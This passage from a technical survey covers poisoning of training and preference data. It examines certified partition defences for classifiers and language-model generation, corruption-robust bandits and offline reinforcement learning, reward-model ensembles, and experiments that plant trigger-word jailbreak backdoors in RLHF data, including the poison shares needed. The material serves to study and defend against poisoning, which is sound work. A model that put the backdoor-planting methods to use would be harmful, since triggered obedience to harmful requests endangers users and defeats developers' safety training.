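Suppose 250 models cast 140 votes for one answer, 60 for another and 50 for other answers. The gap is 80, so the condition holds up to k = 39. With 40 changes, the attacker could force a tie at 100 votes each. Levine and Feizi break ties by a fixed order of the answers, so their certificate is 40 if that order favours the original winner and 39 if it doesn't.

Replacing an example counts as a deletion plus an insertion, which may fall in different shards, so a budget of 39 covers 39 insertions but only 19 replacements. A label flip also counts as two changes, unless the rule that assigns shards ignores the label. A developer could also put all of an annotator's comparisons in the same shard, and k would then count annotators, although someone with 40 accounts would still count as 40 annotators.

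The developer can compute the certificate from already poisoned data. If the dataset differs from the clean one by at most 39 insertions and deletions, the clean dataset would have produced the same answer. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that this also covers backdoors, provided the trigger has no effect on models trained on clean data.

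### More shards, weaker models

A certificate cannot exceed half the number of shards, so a large certificate requires many shards, which leaves each model less data to learn from. The table gives some of Levine and Feizi's results. The last column shows the number of changes at which half of the test images still had a correct, certified answer.

| Dataset | What the attacker may do | Shards | Accuracy without poison | Changes tolerated |
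|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Insert or delete images | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | Insert or delete images | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | Insert or delete images | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Insert or delete images | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Flip labels | 50 | 90.9% | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | Flip labels | 1,000 | 89.0% | 392 |

With 250 shards, each CIFAR-10 model trained on about 200 images and was right only 35% of the time. The vote was more accurate than the individual models, but far less accurate than an ordinary network, which reaches 90% or more on this dataset. Training 50 CIFAR-10 models took about 75 minutes on one GPU, and training 3,000 MNIST models took about 13.5 hours, though the models can be trained in parallel.

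The results for label flips are much better because the images are trustworthy. Every model can use features learned from all 50,000 images without their labels, and only the labels have to be divided into shards. With 1,000 shards, each model gets about 50 labels, which is enough for 76% accuracy.

### Smoothing, bagging and better votes

The first certificates for individual predictions came from randomized smoothing. Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, imagine flipping every training label with probability q, training a classifier on the result, and taking a majority vote over all possible random flips. An attacker's few flips then make little difference to the distribution of training sets. If a share p of the vote goes to the winner of a two-way choice, no r label flips can change the outcome as long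 as

$$r \le \frac{\ln\big(4p(1-p)\big)}{2(1-2q)\,\ln\big(q/(1-q)\big)}$$

A 99% majority certifies 19 flips when the noise level q is 0.4, but none when q is 0.1. More noise lets a given majority certify more flips, but it also makes large majorities rarer. A tighter bound that takes longer to compute certifies about twice as many flips.

Training thousands of classifiers on noisy labels would be slow, so Rosenfeld and colleagues use a linear least-squares classifier on fixed features. Its prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, which lets them bound the vote mathematically without sampling labels, using little more computation than ordinary classification. On the Dogfish photographs, 23 flips were enough to change an undefended model's prediction on more than 99% of test images. The smoothed model's predictions were certified correct against 23 flips on 81.3% of test images.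 On CIFAR-10, it certified half of the test images against 175 flips, compared with 392 for the label-flip version of DPA.

Bagging trains each model on a random sample of the data, and the samples may overlap. *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jia, Cao and Gong, 2020) certified 91.1% accuracy on MNIST against 100 modified, deleted or inserted examples. The certificate has a small chance of being wrong because it relies on an estimate of the vote from a limited number of samples. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) reports that these randomized methods certified less than 40% of CIFAR-10 images against 10 changes, while DPA certified over 46% with no chance of error.

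Finite aggregation uses overlapping shards without random sampling. It splits the data into S × d small parts and gives each part to d of S × d models, so that each model still sees 1/S of the data. An example now affects d models, but some of them may already vote against the winner, which leaves the attacker less to gain. In DPA, one change can close the gap by two votes. In finite aggregation, if half of the models that use a given part vote for the winner and a quarter for the runner-up, a change to that part can close the gap by the equivalent of only 1 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 1.25 votes. With S = 50 and d = 32, the share of CIFAR-10 images certified against 10 changes rose from 46.4% with DPA to 50.3%. Accuracy without poison hardly changed, but the method required training 1,600 models instead of 50.

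A run-off uses the votes that DPA ignores. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) takes the two answers with the most votes, then has each model vote for whichever of the two it scores higher. If 35 of the 50 stray votes in the earlier example go to the leader and 15 to the runner-up, the result is 175–75, and the certificate for that round rises from 39 to 49. The attacker could also knock the leader out in the first round or replace the runner-up with a stronger opponent, so the final certificate is the smallest number of changes that any route requires. On CIFAR-10, adding a run-off to finite aggregation raised certified accuracy by up to 4.7 percentage points. In some cases, DPA with a run-off beat finite aggregation with about 1/32 of the training computation.

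All these scores come from small image classifiers of 2020 to 2023 and are now mostly of historical interest. They also assume that the attacker can use the whole budget separately on each test image. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) calculates how many predictions a single poisoned dataset can change. If an attacker can change either of two predictions but not both, separate certificates guarantee neither, while a collective certificate guarantees that at least one stays unchanged.

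### The lethal dose conjecture

The gains from better voting may have been modest because of a limit on every possible defence, proposed in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022). Suppose the most data-efficient learning method needs n clean examples to answer a given input correctly with some fixed probability. According to the conjecture, an attacker who knows the clean distribution could then reduce accuracy on that input to guessing by changing on the order of N/n examples in a training set of N.

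The argument compares two plausible distributions that require different answers and are a total variation distance δ apart. Any method needs at least about 1/δ examples to tell them apart, because a smaller sample probably contains nothing on which they differ. An attacker can make one look like the other by changing a share δ of the data. If 1/δ examples are also enough, then n is about 1/δ and the attack takes about N/n changes. Wang and colleagues prove the conjecture for two simple tasks, matching clusters of examples to their labels and memorizing the labels of unrelated inputs. They also derive the same scaling for classes with Gaussian distributions.

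DPA comes close to this limit. If 1,000 images are enough to train a fairly good model, 50,000 images can be split into 50 shards, which allows a certificate of up to 24 changes. According to the conjecture, no defence could tolerate more than some constant multiple of 50 changes. If so, larger certificates require models that learn from less data. Wang and colleagues tested this by training DPA's models on automatically altered copies of the images as well as the originals. At similar accuracy, the number of tolerated changes roughly doubled on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled on a dataset of German traffic signs.

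The conjecture concerns one input at a time. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that the conjecture may overestimate the effect of attacks on many inputs at once, since the same poisoned examples may not work for all of them.

Close preference questions do not seem to fit the conjecture. For a 51–49 question, a majority vote needs about 4,100 honest answers to be right 90% of the time, so with a million answers, N/n is about 240. But a plain majority vote of 510,000 to 490,000 withstands 9,999 flips, and the ratio of flips withstood to N/n grows without limit as the question gets closer. The argument fails because δ is 0.02 here, and 1/δ = 50 answers are far too few to identify the majority. DPA with shards of 4,100 answers would certify fewer than 100 changes, so coarse shards lose most of the protection that a simple count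 would provide.

### Why generated text needs a different certificate

A language model chooses each token based on the ones before it, so DPA's certificate for the tenth token holds only if the first nine stay the same. If an attacker changes the third, the models vote on the tenth based on different preceding text.

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) deals with this by certifying the text from its beginning. All the shard models vote on the first token, the winning token is appended to the prompt, and they vote again. If the attacker's budget is within every token's certificate, the first token cannot change, so the second vote follows the same text, and the same reasoning applies to each later token. Three tokens with certificates of 39, 12 and 25 are therefore safe together against up to 12 changes, the smallest of the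 three certificates.

Ghitu and Wicker call this property stability, meaning that no token changes, which is often stricter than necessary. Advice on cleaning a worktop can safely begin with "You" or "To", but it must not recommend mixing bleach with ammonia. Their second property, validity, means that the attacker cannot produce a specified harmful output. To test a harmful phrase, they put its first few tokens after the prompt and check how many changes would make the ensemble choose the next token. This also covers cases where the model has already begun the phrase.

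Targeted Partition Aggregation (TPA) calculates that number. The target token has to overtake every rival, so the cheapest attack always takes the next vote from whichever rival is in the lead. Suppose ten models cast six votes for token A, four for token B and none for the target:

| Shards changed | Token A | Token B | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
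| 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The target wins only after four changes, so validity holds against three. Stability holds against none, because one change produces a 5–5 tie between A and B. In general, if the target starts with $v_t$ votes and each rival c has $V_c$, the attacker needs the smallest k for which

$$\sum_{c \ne t} \max\big(0,\; V_c - (v_t + k - 1)\big) \le k$$

Ghitu and Wicker's printed formula appears to return the target's final vote count instead of the number of votes moved. The two are the same if the target starts at zero, as in the table. But if the target trails 300 votes to 200, the printed formula gives 250, although 51 changes are enough. If their experiments used this version, some of the validity certificates below are too large.

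### Tool calls

In the largest experiment, Ghitu and Wicker certified which external tool an AI agent would call, counting any other valid call as harmful. They split 50,000 training examples covering 150 tools into 500 shards of 100 and fine-tuned a copy of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, a 1-billion-parameter model, on each. The median certificate was 249 changes, or 0.5% of the data, which is almost the maximum possible with 500 shards. Their budget counts insertions and deletions, so replacing an example may again count as two changes.

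The ensemble chose the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. It was not compared with one model fine-tuned on all 50,000 examples, so it is unclear how much accuracy the ensemble loses. Running the 500 models one after another on a single GPU took 150 seconds per response, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. With enough hardware, running them all in parallel would remove the delay but not the extra computation. Fine-tuning only the last three layers, so that the models could share the rest, made responses up to 5.9 times faster but lowered accuracy to 54% and the median certificate to 163.

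### Preference training

Ghitu and Wicker split a public dataset of human preference comparisons into 20 shards and trained a model on each with DPO. The table gives the share of prompts for which they could certify the first token of the response.

| Model | Stable against 1 change, plain vote | Stable against 9, plain vote | Stable against 9, run-off | Valid against 9, TPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
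| OLMo-1B | 94.6% | 45.5% | 62.0% | 54.8% |
| Gemma2-2B | 86.3% | 9.6% | 42.4% | 26.2% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 91.8% | 22.5% | 53.9% | 38.6% |

Nine changes are a tiny part of a dataset with well over 100,000 comparisons, but with 20 shards a plain vote can certify hardly more. Certifying against nine changes takes a vote gap of at least 19, which requires all 20 models to agree. Longer responses are harder to certify. Against one change, the plain vote certified a stable opening of about six tokens on average and the run-off about eight. Against nine changes, no method averaged more than 1.3 tokens. Validity lasted longer, with TPA ruling out the harmful response for an average of 20 to 25 tokens against one change and eight or nine against nine changes.

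Ghitu and Wicker also report over 90% validity against nine changes with a collective certificate, which gives a higher figure when no single poisoned dataset can succeed on every prompt. The reported validity looks doubtful because an attacker who controls nine shards controls nine votes on every prompt at once, so a collective certificate should add little. It added less than one percentage point for the stability of OLMo-1B's first token, but it raised the validity figure from 54.8% to 99.0%. The printed optimization problem also rules out changes to shards that don't yet vote for the target, which are the ones an attacker would change, whereas the accompanying proof rules out changes to shards that already do.

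Ghitu and Wicker conclude that supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example responses, is much more secure than DPO because it produced far larger certificates. The results are not directly comparable, though, because the supervised models chose among 150 tools and used 500 shards, while the DPO models wrote free text and used 20. Having only 20 shards limits any stability certificate to about ten changes, and half of OLMo-1B's first tokens withstood at least seven changes. A fair test would use the same task and number of shards for both methods.

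The computation needed for inference is a problem here too, because all 20 models must vote before any can continue. If each model writes five tokens on its own and the models then vote on the whole phrase, checking validity takes about a fifth of the computation. Votes can split among slightly different phrases, which weakens the certificate. But in Ghitu and Wicker's tests, later phrases were easier to certify, because the models often gave the same standard refusal.

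### Measured protection against a backdoor

Partitioning may protect against real attacks much better than its certificates guarantee, because one poisoned example rarely controls a whole model. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned about 10% of the preference data so that a trigger phrase would make the model mention a chosen subject, such as Tesla or immigration. A single OLMo-1B model trained on this data mentioned Tesla 48.9 percentage points more often than a clean model did, while the 20-model ensemble mentioned it 5.7 points more often. For Qwen1.5-4B and immigration, the increases were 40.5 and 2.9 points. The ensemble did better in all 24 comparisons.

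No certificate explains this result, since an attacker who controls 10% of the data can put poisoned examples in every shard. Voting may not fully explain it either. The single model trained for 5,000 steps and each ensemble member for 250, so each member saw about a twentieth as many poisoned examples. The experiment did not include a single model trained for 250 steps, which would show how much of the protection came from shorter training.

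### Poison outside the certificate

All 500 tool-calling models started from the same pretrained model. If that model already contained a backdoor, they would all inherit it and probably vote the same way when the trigger appeared, so the harmful output could receive the largest possible certificate. The certificates for label flips also don't cover an attacker who can poison the data behind the shared features. To cover pretraining as well, a developer would have to pretrain a separate model on each shard.

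The certificate guarantees nothing if an attacker changes more than k examples, and developers rarely know how many have been changed. Certifying against the 250 documents that planted a simple backdoor in the pretraining experiments would require a gap of 501 votes, which takes at least 501 separately pretrained models even if they all agree.

A certificate also applies only to the input and output it was computed for. An operator can compute one for each response and send weakly certified responses to a person for review, but a high average certificate on test prompts does not protect an unusual prompt that an attacker has chosen. Certifying validity also requires a list of harmful outputs made in advance. This list can be complete when the output is the name of a tool, but not when it is free text. For example, a certificate that rules out one sentence recommending bleach and ammonia does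 not cover the same advice in other words.

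## What can be guaranteed when numerical rewards are corrupted?

Poisoning certificates depend on how many examples an attacker changed. For numerical rewards, the size of each change also matters, as does its timing if the learner uses early rewards to decide what to try next. Guarantees for corrupted rewards therefore bound how much true reward the learner loses, given the total corruption or the share of corrupted records.

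### A few bad rewards at the start

The simplest setting is the multi-armed bandit. In each of T rounds, a learner picks one of K options and sees a reward between 0 and 1 for that option only. For example, a website chooses which advert to show and counts a click as 1. Let $\mu_i$ be the mean reward of option i, μ* that of the best option, and $\Delta_i = \mu^* - \mu_i$ the gap between them. Regret is the expected reward that the learner gives up by not always picking the best option:

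$$\text{Regret} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (\mu^* - \mu_{i_t})$$

Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, added an attacker to this setting, with click fraud and fake reviews in mind. In each round, the attacker sees the reward $r_i^t$ that every option would give and may replace it with $\tilde r_i^t$. The learner then draws an option at random. The attacker knows the probabilities but not the result of the draw. The total corruption is

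$$C = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \max_i \left|\tilde r_i^t - r_i^t\right|$$

Active arm elimination, a standard bandit method, tries the options in turn and permanently drops one when its average reward is clearly below another's. It treats an option's average after n tries as accurate to within about √(ln T/n). On clean data, each inferior option adds regret of order log T/Δ.

Suppose people click on advert A 60% of the time and on advert B 50% of the time, and the website shows a million adverts. On clean data, the learner drops B after showing each advert about 5,500 times, and loses about 550 clicks by doing so. If an attacker deletes every click on A from the start, the learner drops A after about 220 views of each, by which point the attacker has deleted about 133 clicks. Because the learner never shows A again, it cannot detect the mistake, and it loses about 100,000 clicks.

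A learner that knows an upper limit on C can avoid this by adding C/n to its margin of error. With a limit of 133, it would keep A. But it would take about twice as long to drop B on clean data, and in practice nobody knows C.

### Slow layers that correct fast ones

Lykouris and colleagues remove the need to know C by running many copies of the elimination method at different speeds:

1. Start about log₂ T copies, called layers, each with its own averages.
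2. In each round, choose layer ℓ with probability $2^{-\ell}$, giving any leftover probability to layer 1. That layer picks an option and records the reward.
3. When a layer drops an option, drop it from all faster layers too.
4. If the chosen layer has no options left, use one from the fastest layer that still has some.

The attacker doesn't know which layer will record an altered reward. Layer 8, which runs in one round out of 256, receives on average 1/256 of the corruption. With C = 133, that is about half a click, so its averages are nearly clean. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is at most of order

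$$\sum_{i \ne i^*} \frac{K\,C\,\log(KT/\delta) + \log T}{\Delta_i}\,\log(KT/\delta)$$

Here C is multiplied by 1/Δ because a layer needs about 1/Δ² turns to drop an inferior option, and a layer slow enough to be safe gets a turn only about once every C rounds. The learner may therefore lose Δ per round for C/Δ² rounds, or C/Δ in total. In the advert example, layer 8 would need about 2.8 million rounds to drop B. The bound is therefore useless for a run of one million rounds, although faster layers might recover sooner.

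### From a multiplicative to an additive cost

The following year, Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, reduced the cost of corruption with an algorithm called BARBAR. It never drops an option for good. It divides the run into increasingly long epochs and estimates each gap from the previous epoch alone. In the next epoch, it tries each option a number of times proportional to one over its estimated gap squared, in random order. An option that looked bad because of an attack still gets some tries, and the false data soon stop affecting the estimates. The regret is at most of order

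$$K\,C + \sum_{i \ne i^*} \frac{1}{\Delta_i}$$

up to logarithmic factors in the second term. With ten options and nine gaps of 0.1, the corruption term falls from about 900C to 10C, again ignoring logarithms.

BARBAR's published constants are large. With two adverts and a 1% chance of failure, it shows each advert about 10,600 times in the first epoch alone. In the example, it would show A and B equally often for all million rounds, losing 50,000 clicks. The theorem is informative about how the number of lost clicks grows with C, but not about runs of this length.

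The factor K arises because an attacker can make the best option look worthless for a whole epoch. All the options then look equally good, and the next epoch becomes K times as long. Hu and Chen (2025), in *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits*, fix the epoch lengths in advance and give the spare tries to the option that looked best. This reduces the corruption term to order C. Hu and Chen note that another family of algorithms had already achieved this, but those algorithms solve an optimization problem in every round.

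No algorithm can guarantee regret below order C, even if it knows the total corruption C. Gupta and colleagues prove this with two options, one with a true reward of 0 in every round and the other with a true reward of 1. In each of the first 2C rounds, the attacker swaps the two rewards with probability 1/2, which makes the expected corruption C. The options look identical during those rounds, so the learner picks the worse one about half the time and loses about C in reward.

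### An attacker who sees the choice first

These guarantees assume that the attacker acts before the learner's random draw. Someone who rates a chatbot's answer has already seen it, so they have more power. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (Zuo, 2020) studies this stronger attacker against UCB, a popular algorithm that picks the option with the highest plausible mean. Over T rounds, the corruption needed to steer UCB towards a chosen option grows only as √log T. Extending the run from a million rounds to a trillion therefore increases the corruption needed by at most about 40%.

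In *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024) prove regret bounds of order √(KT) + KC² and KC√T for robust algorithms that don't know C. With two options and a million rounds, both bounds exceed the total available reward once C reaches about 700, ignoring constants. Against the weaker attacker, the corresponding term, KC, would be only 1,400.

Algorithms that perform well on clean data can be attacked this way with less corruption. *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2020) considers two options with rewards of 1/4 and 1/8. If an algorithm guarantees a regret of at most R on clean data, it can pick the second option at most 8R times, since each pick adds 1/8 to the regret. Now suppose the second option's true reward is 3/8, and the attacker lowers it to 1/8 whenever the learner picks it. The learner sees the same rewards as before,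 so it again picks the second option at most 8R times, and the total corruption is at most 8R × 1/4 = 2R. If R is at most T/16, where T is the number of rounds, the learner picks the first option, which is now the worse one, in at least half of the rounds. An algorithm with a clean regret of 500 would fail against a total corruption of 1,000, however long the run.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

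A bandit learner can recover by trying an option again, but in offline reinforcement learning the learner has only a fixed set of records, such as past medical treatments and their results. Each record contains a state s, an action a, a reward r and the next state s′, and a policy acts for H steps. Zhang, Chen and colleagues consider strong contamination of such records in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They assume that rewards and transitions are linear in d known features φ(s, a). If every state–action pair has its own feature, d is the number of pairs.

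Their algorithm, robust least-squares value iteration, works backwards from the last step:

1. Split the records at random into H parts, one for each step, and set the value of everything after the last step to zero.
2. For step h, use robust regression to predict $r + \hat V_{h+1}(s')$, the reward plus the estimated value of the next state, from φ(s, a).
3. Subtract a penalty Γ(s, a) if the data do not cover all actions well, and clip the result to the possible range.
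4. Let the policy take the action with the highest estimate, use that estimate as $\hat V_h(s)$, and go on to step h − 1.

With uniform coverage, the algorithm needs no penalty and does not need to know ε. Uniform coverage means that the features vary by at least some ξ > 0 in every direction, or more precisely that the smallest eigenvalue of their second-moment matrix is at least ξ. As the number of records grows, the loss of reward falls to at most order

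$$\frac{(\sigma + H)\,H^2\,\epsilon}{\xi}$$

where σ measures the noise in the rewards. Since ξ can be at most 1/d, this is at best about H³dε. Zhang and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee a loss below order dHε, whatever the size of the dataset.

### Where the dimension comes in

The factor d arises because the learner has to estimate a separate reward for every state–action pair, and an attacker can concentrate on one of them. The spectral filter's error does not grow with the dimension when it estimates a mean, because every example carries information about that same mean.

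Suppose a dataset has a million records covering 1,000 state-action pairs (100 states and 10 actions). The least common pair appears in at most 1,000 records. An attacker who controls 0.01% of the data, or 100 records, can corrupt at least a tenth of that pair's records. By changing failures (0) to successes (1), they can raise its average reward by up to 0.1. With 0.1% of the data, they can rewrite every record of the pair. In general, if there are d pairs, an attacker who controls a share ε of the dataset can control a share of at least dε of one pair's records, so nothing can be guaranteed once d reaches about 1/ε. The attacker only needs to change rewards and doesn't have to see the individual records first.

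Robust regression still keeps the average error over the dataset small. But a policy picks the action with the highest estimate, which may well be the one the attacker inflated. If that action is rare in the dataset, even a large error on it barely changes the average, just as a backdoor with a rare trigger barely changes a model's average error.

With d = 1,000 and H = 10, and again ignoring constants, the theorems do not settle whether a learner can be sure of finding a useful policy when ε is between 0.001% and 0.1%. The upper bound reaches the maximum total reward of 10 at 0.001%, while the lower bound does not reach it until 0.1%.

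### Incomplete coverage

Real datasets rarely cover every action. Zhang and colleagues therefore also prove a bound that needs the data to cover only the policy one wants to match. For separate state–action pairs, the condition number κ is the largest ratio between how often that policy visits a pair and how often the pair appears in the data. The penalty Γ makes the learner avoid actions that the data cover badly. With unlimited data, the loss is then at most of order

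$$H^2\,d\,\sqrt{\kappa\,\epsilon}$$

up to logarithms, if σ is no larger than H. The algorithm needs to know ε, or a good upper limit on it, to set the penalty.

Zhang and colleagues prove that every algorithm needs this knowledge. Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients received treatment A, and the records show that all 100 recovered. The other 9,900 received treatment B, and half recovered. If the data are clean, A is better. If an attacker altered 1% of the records, A may have failed every time. A learner that does well on all clean datasets must choose A. If A actually always fails, none of the learner's patients recover, though half would have recovered with B, and this happens even though the data cover B almost perfectly. An online learner could try A on more patients.

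*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2023) extends these results beyond linear models and measures the cumulative amount of corruption instead of the share of altered records. Other papers, including *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026), use the same attacker and similar coverage conditions for preference data.

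### Combining several reward models

In RLHF, an error in the reward model can affect every step of the policy's training. A common defence is to train several reward models and combine their scores. The table shows three ways to combine five models' scores.

| Output | Scores | Mean | Median | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad, one model wrong | 1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 1.1, 9.0 | 2.64 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Good, one model wrong | 5.0, 5.2, 4.9, 5.1, −9.0 | 2.24 | 5.0 | −9.0 |
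| Bad, all models wrong | 9.0, 9.2, 8.9, 9.1, 9.0 | 9.04 | 9.0 | 8.9 |

Taking the minimum protects against inflated scores as long as one model is right, but a low score from a single corrupted model can rule out any good output. The median tolerates errors in either direction from two of the five models. None of the three rules helps when all the models make the same mistake.

A fourth rule subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the mean. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive this rule, the mean and the minimum from one formula:

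$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right]$$

The average is over the models' scores r, and β plays the same role as in DPO. The formula gives the mean when β is very large and the minimum when β is very small. In between, it is roughly the mean minus variance/(2β). For the first row of the table, β = 1 gives 1.27.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out which errors survive averaging. Suppose model j's error is $c + u_j$, where all J models share c, and each model has its own independent $u_j$. Then

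$$\text{Var}(\text{mean error}) = \text{Var}(c) + \frac{\text{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{disagreement}] = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\text{Var}(u)$$

Adding models reduces only the second part of the error. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.5, a hundred models reduce error slightly less than two independent ones would. Disagreement among the models does not depend on c. Afrin and Shihab prove that a shared error cannot be detected from the scores alone, because truly better outputs would produce the same scores. Detecting it requires outside evidence of quality.

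Models trained on the same poisoned data share the error the poison causes. If an attacker has reversed a preference in the data, retraining with another random seed does not correct it. Training each model on a separate part of the data, as in DPA, helps only if the poison reaches a minority of the parts. If it reaches two of five, for example, the median of the five models' scores stays within the range of the three clean ones.

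### Experiments with ensembles

The experiments below tested ordinary errors or random label noise, not deliberate poisoning, so they are only indirect evidence about attacks.

Disagreement between models helps to find errors that they do not share. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) trained five preference models on separate parts of a public dataset, with labels from an artificial judge. On the tenth of comparisons where the models disagreed most, their combined judgement was right 59.4% of the time. Where they disagreed least, it was right 92.0% of the time, so 8% of those judgements were wrong with almost no disagreement to signal the error.

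Using models from different developers does not prevent shared errors either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on the average judgement of four language models from different families, including the model being trained. The model's accuracy on school mathematics problems rose at first, then fell with longer training while the average reward kept rising.

Corrupted labels can also give reward models the same bias. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), reward models trained with half of the labels swapped at random, which makes the labels pure noise, tended to score longer answers higher rather than scoring at random. The correlation between length and reward rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39. An ensemble of such models would probably share this bias.

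Models trained on the same data can disagree widely, so disagreement between models is not a sign of poisoning. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten small scoring layers on top of one frozen language model, using the same preferences for each. The average variance of their scores for the same answer was above 4 on each of four test sets.

In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in the final stage of training. Even the separately pretrained ensembles reduced the exploitation of reward errors but did not eliminate it.

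*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) comes closest to testing an attack, by adding 25% label noise. When the ensemble picked the best of many answers by mean score, stronger selection eventually made the true quality worse, but this did not happen when it used the minimum score or penalized disagreement among the models. Random noise at that rate leaves the majority preference intact, however. An attacker who chose which labels to flip could reverse a 60–40 preference with the same number of flips, and every model trained on those labels would learn the wrong preference.

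## How much harm can poisoned preference data do?

In experiments, researchers have poisoned between 0.3% and 10% of the preference data. The share depends mostly on what they wanted the model to do and whether they tested the reward model or the policy trained with it.

### Where a false preference can hide

Preference datasets contain a lot of honest disagreement. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) trained a reward model on about 42,500 comparisons of chatbot answers from a public Anthropic dataset. The model agreed with the human choice on only 73% of clean test comparisons, which they call very strong performance for this task. If the training labels are similar, a good reward model would disagree with about 11,500 of them. An attacker's 212 false labels, or 0.5% of the dataset, would hardly be noticeable among these disagreements.

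Having a second annotator judge each comparison would help, but in that dataset a single annotator wrote each prompt and chose between the two answers. Searching for harmful prompts doesn't help, because the dataset is meant to contain them so that the model can learn what to refuse.

Malicious annotators can do more harm when the workforce is small. Wu and colleagues point out that only 70 annotators produced the roughly 330,000 question–answer pairs in a publicly available safety dataset, so four malicious ones could poison nearly 6% of it. They also argue that a drop of more than 10% in test accuracy might not raise suspicion, because developers can attribute it to disagreement among annotators.

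### A backdoor in two stages

In Rando and Tramèr's scenario, a malicious annotator writes harmful requests that contain a secret trigger word and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. The annotator wants to create a backdoor that makes the model obey any harmful request. This attacker can do more than flip labels, because they also control the prompts. Rando and Tramèr simulated the attack by altering randomly chosen comparisons, then measured how often the reward model scored the safer answer higher.

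| Poisoned share | 7B model, no trigger | 7B model, trigger | 13B model, no trigger | 13B model, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | 75.8% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 76.4% | 29.5% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

The models were versions of Meta's LLaMA-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Poisoning 0.5% of the data was enough for the trigger to make both reward models prefer the harmful answer more than half the time. Without the trigger, their accuracy stayed about the same even when 10% was poisoned.

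The policy was much harder to corrupt. Rando and Tramèr used a poisoned reward model to train it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. They then compared its answers to 224 test prompts with and without the trigger. For both model sizes, the backdoor appeared only when they had poisoned at least 5% of the data, or about 2,100 comparisons.

One reason is that the attacker has less control in the second stage. PPO trains on answers that the policy itself generates, and the attacker can neither write nor label them. The poisoned reward model can reinforce a harmful answer only if the policy happens to produce one in response to a prompt with the trigger. Such prompts appear in this stage only because Rando and Tramèr assume that the developer reuses the prompts from the first stage. Using fresh prompts would probably weaken the attack. Rando and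 Tramèr also suggest that RLHF resists small amounts of poison because it already has to work with labels from annotators who often disagree.

Poisoning only prompts about murder lowered the threshold to 3%, although the backdoor worked poorly on other topics. Running PPO over the prompts twice also lowered it to 3%. Counting repeats, the policy then saw more poisoned prompts than in a single pass at 5%, but the backdoor was weaker. Rando and Tramèr infer that the share of poisoned prompts matters more than their number. Souly and colleagues found the opposite for pretraining, and Rando and Tramèr's evidence is weaker, because repeating a prompt differs from adding a new one and they did not vary the amount of clean data while keeping the number of poisoned examples fixed.

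DPO trains a model directly on preference data, so there is no second stage in which a backdoor could be lost. *SAFER* (2025), a paper on safety in reward models, cites an experiment by Pathmanathan and colleagues in which poisoning 0.5% of the preference data was enough to plant harmful backdoors in models trained with DPO.

### Promoting a single answer

An attacker who can only flip labels can try to raise or lower the score of a chosen target, but cannot insert a trigger. Wu and colleagues tested such attacks in four domains. They made the attacker's task as hard as possible by promoting the outcome a clean reward model scored lowest, or demoting the one it scored highest.

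The language-model experiment used LLaMA-7B and a safety dataset of 30,000 comparisons. Flipping 0.3% of the labels, or about 90, gave a 100% success rate for both promotion and demotion, and overall test accuracy hardly changed. Wu and colleagues ran this experiment only once because of its cost. They attribute the result to the dataset's repeated comparisons of a fairly small set of prompts and responses. Many comparisons therefore involve responses identical or very similar to the target, and flipping some of those labels creates a local majority.

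The effect carried over to the policy. Without an attack, the policy picked a randomly chosen target response less than 1% of the time. Flipping 1% of the labels raised that rate to 93%, and flipping 5% raised it to 99%.

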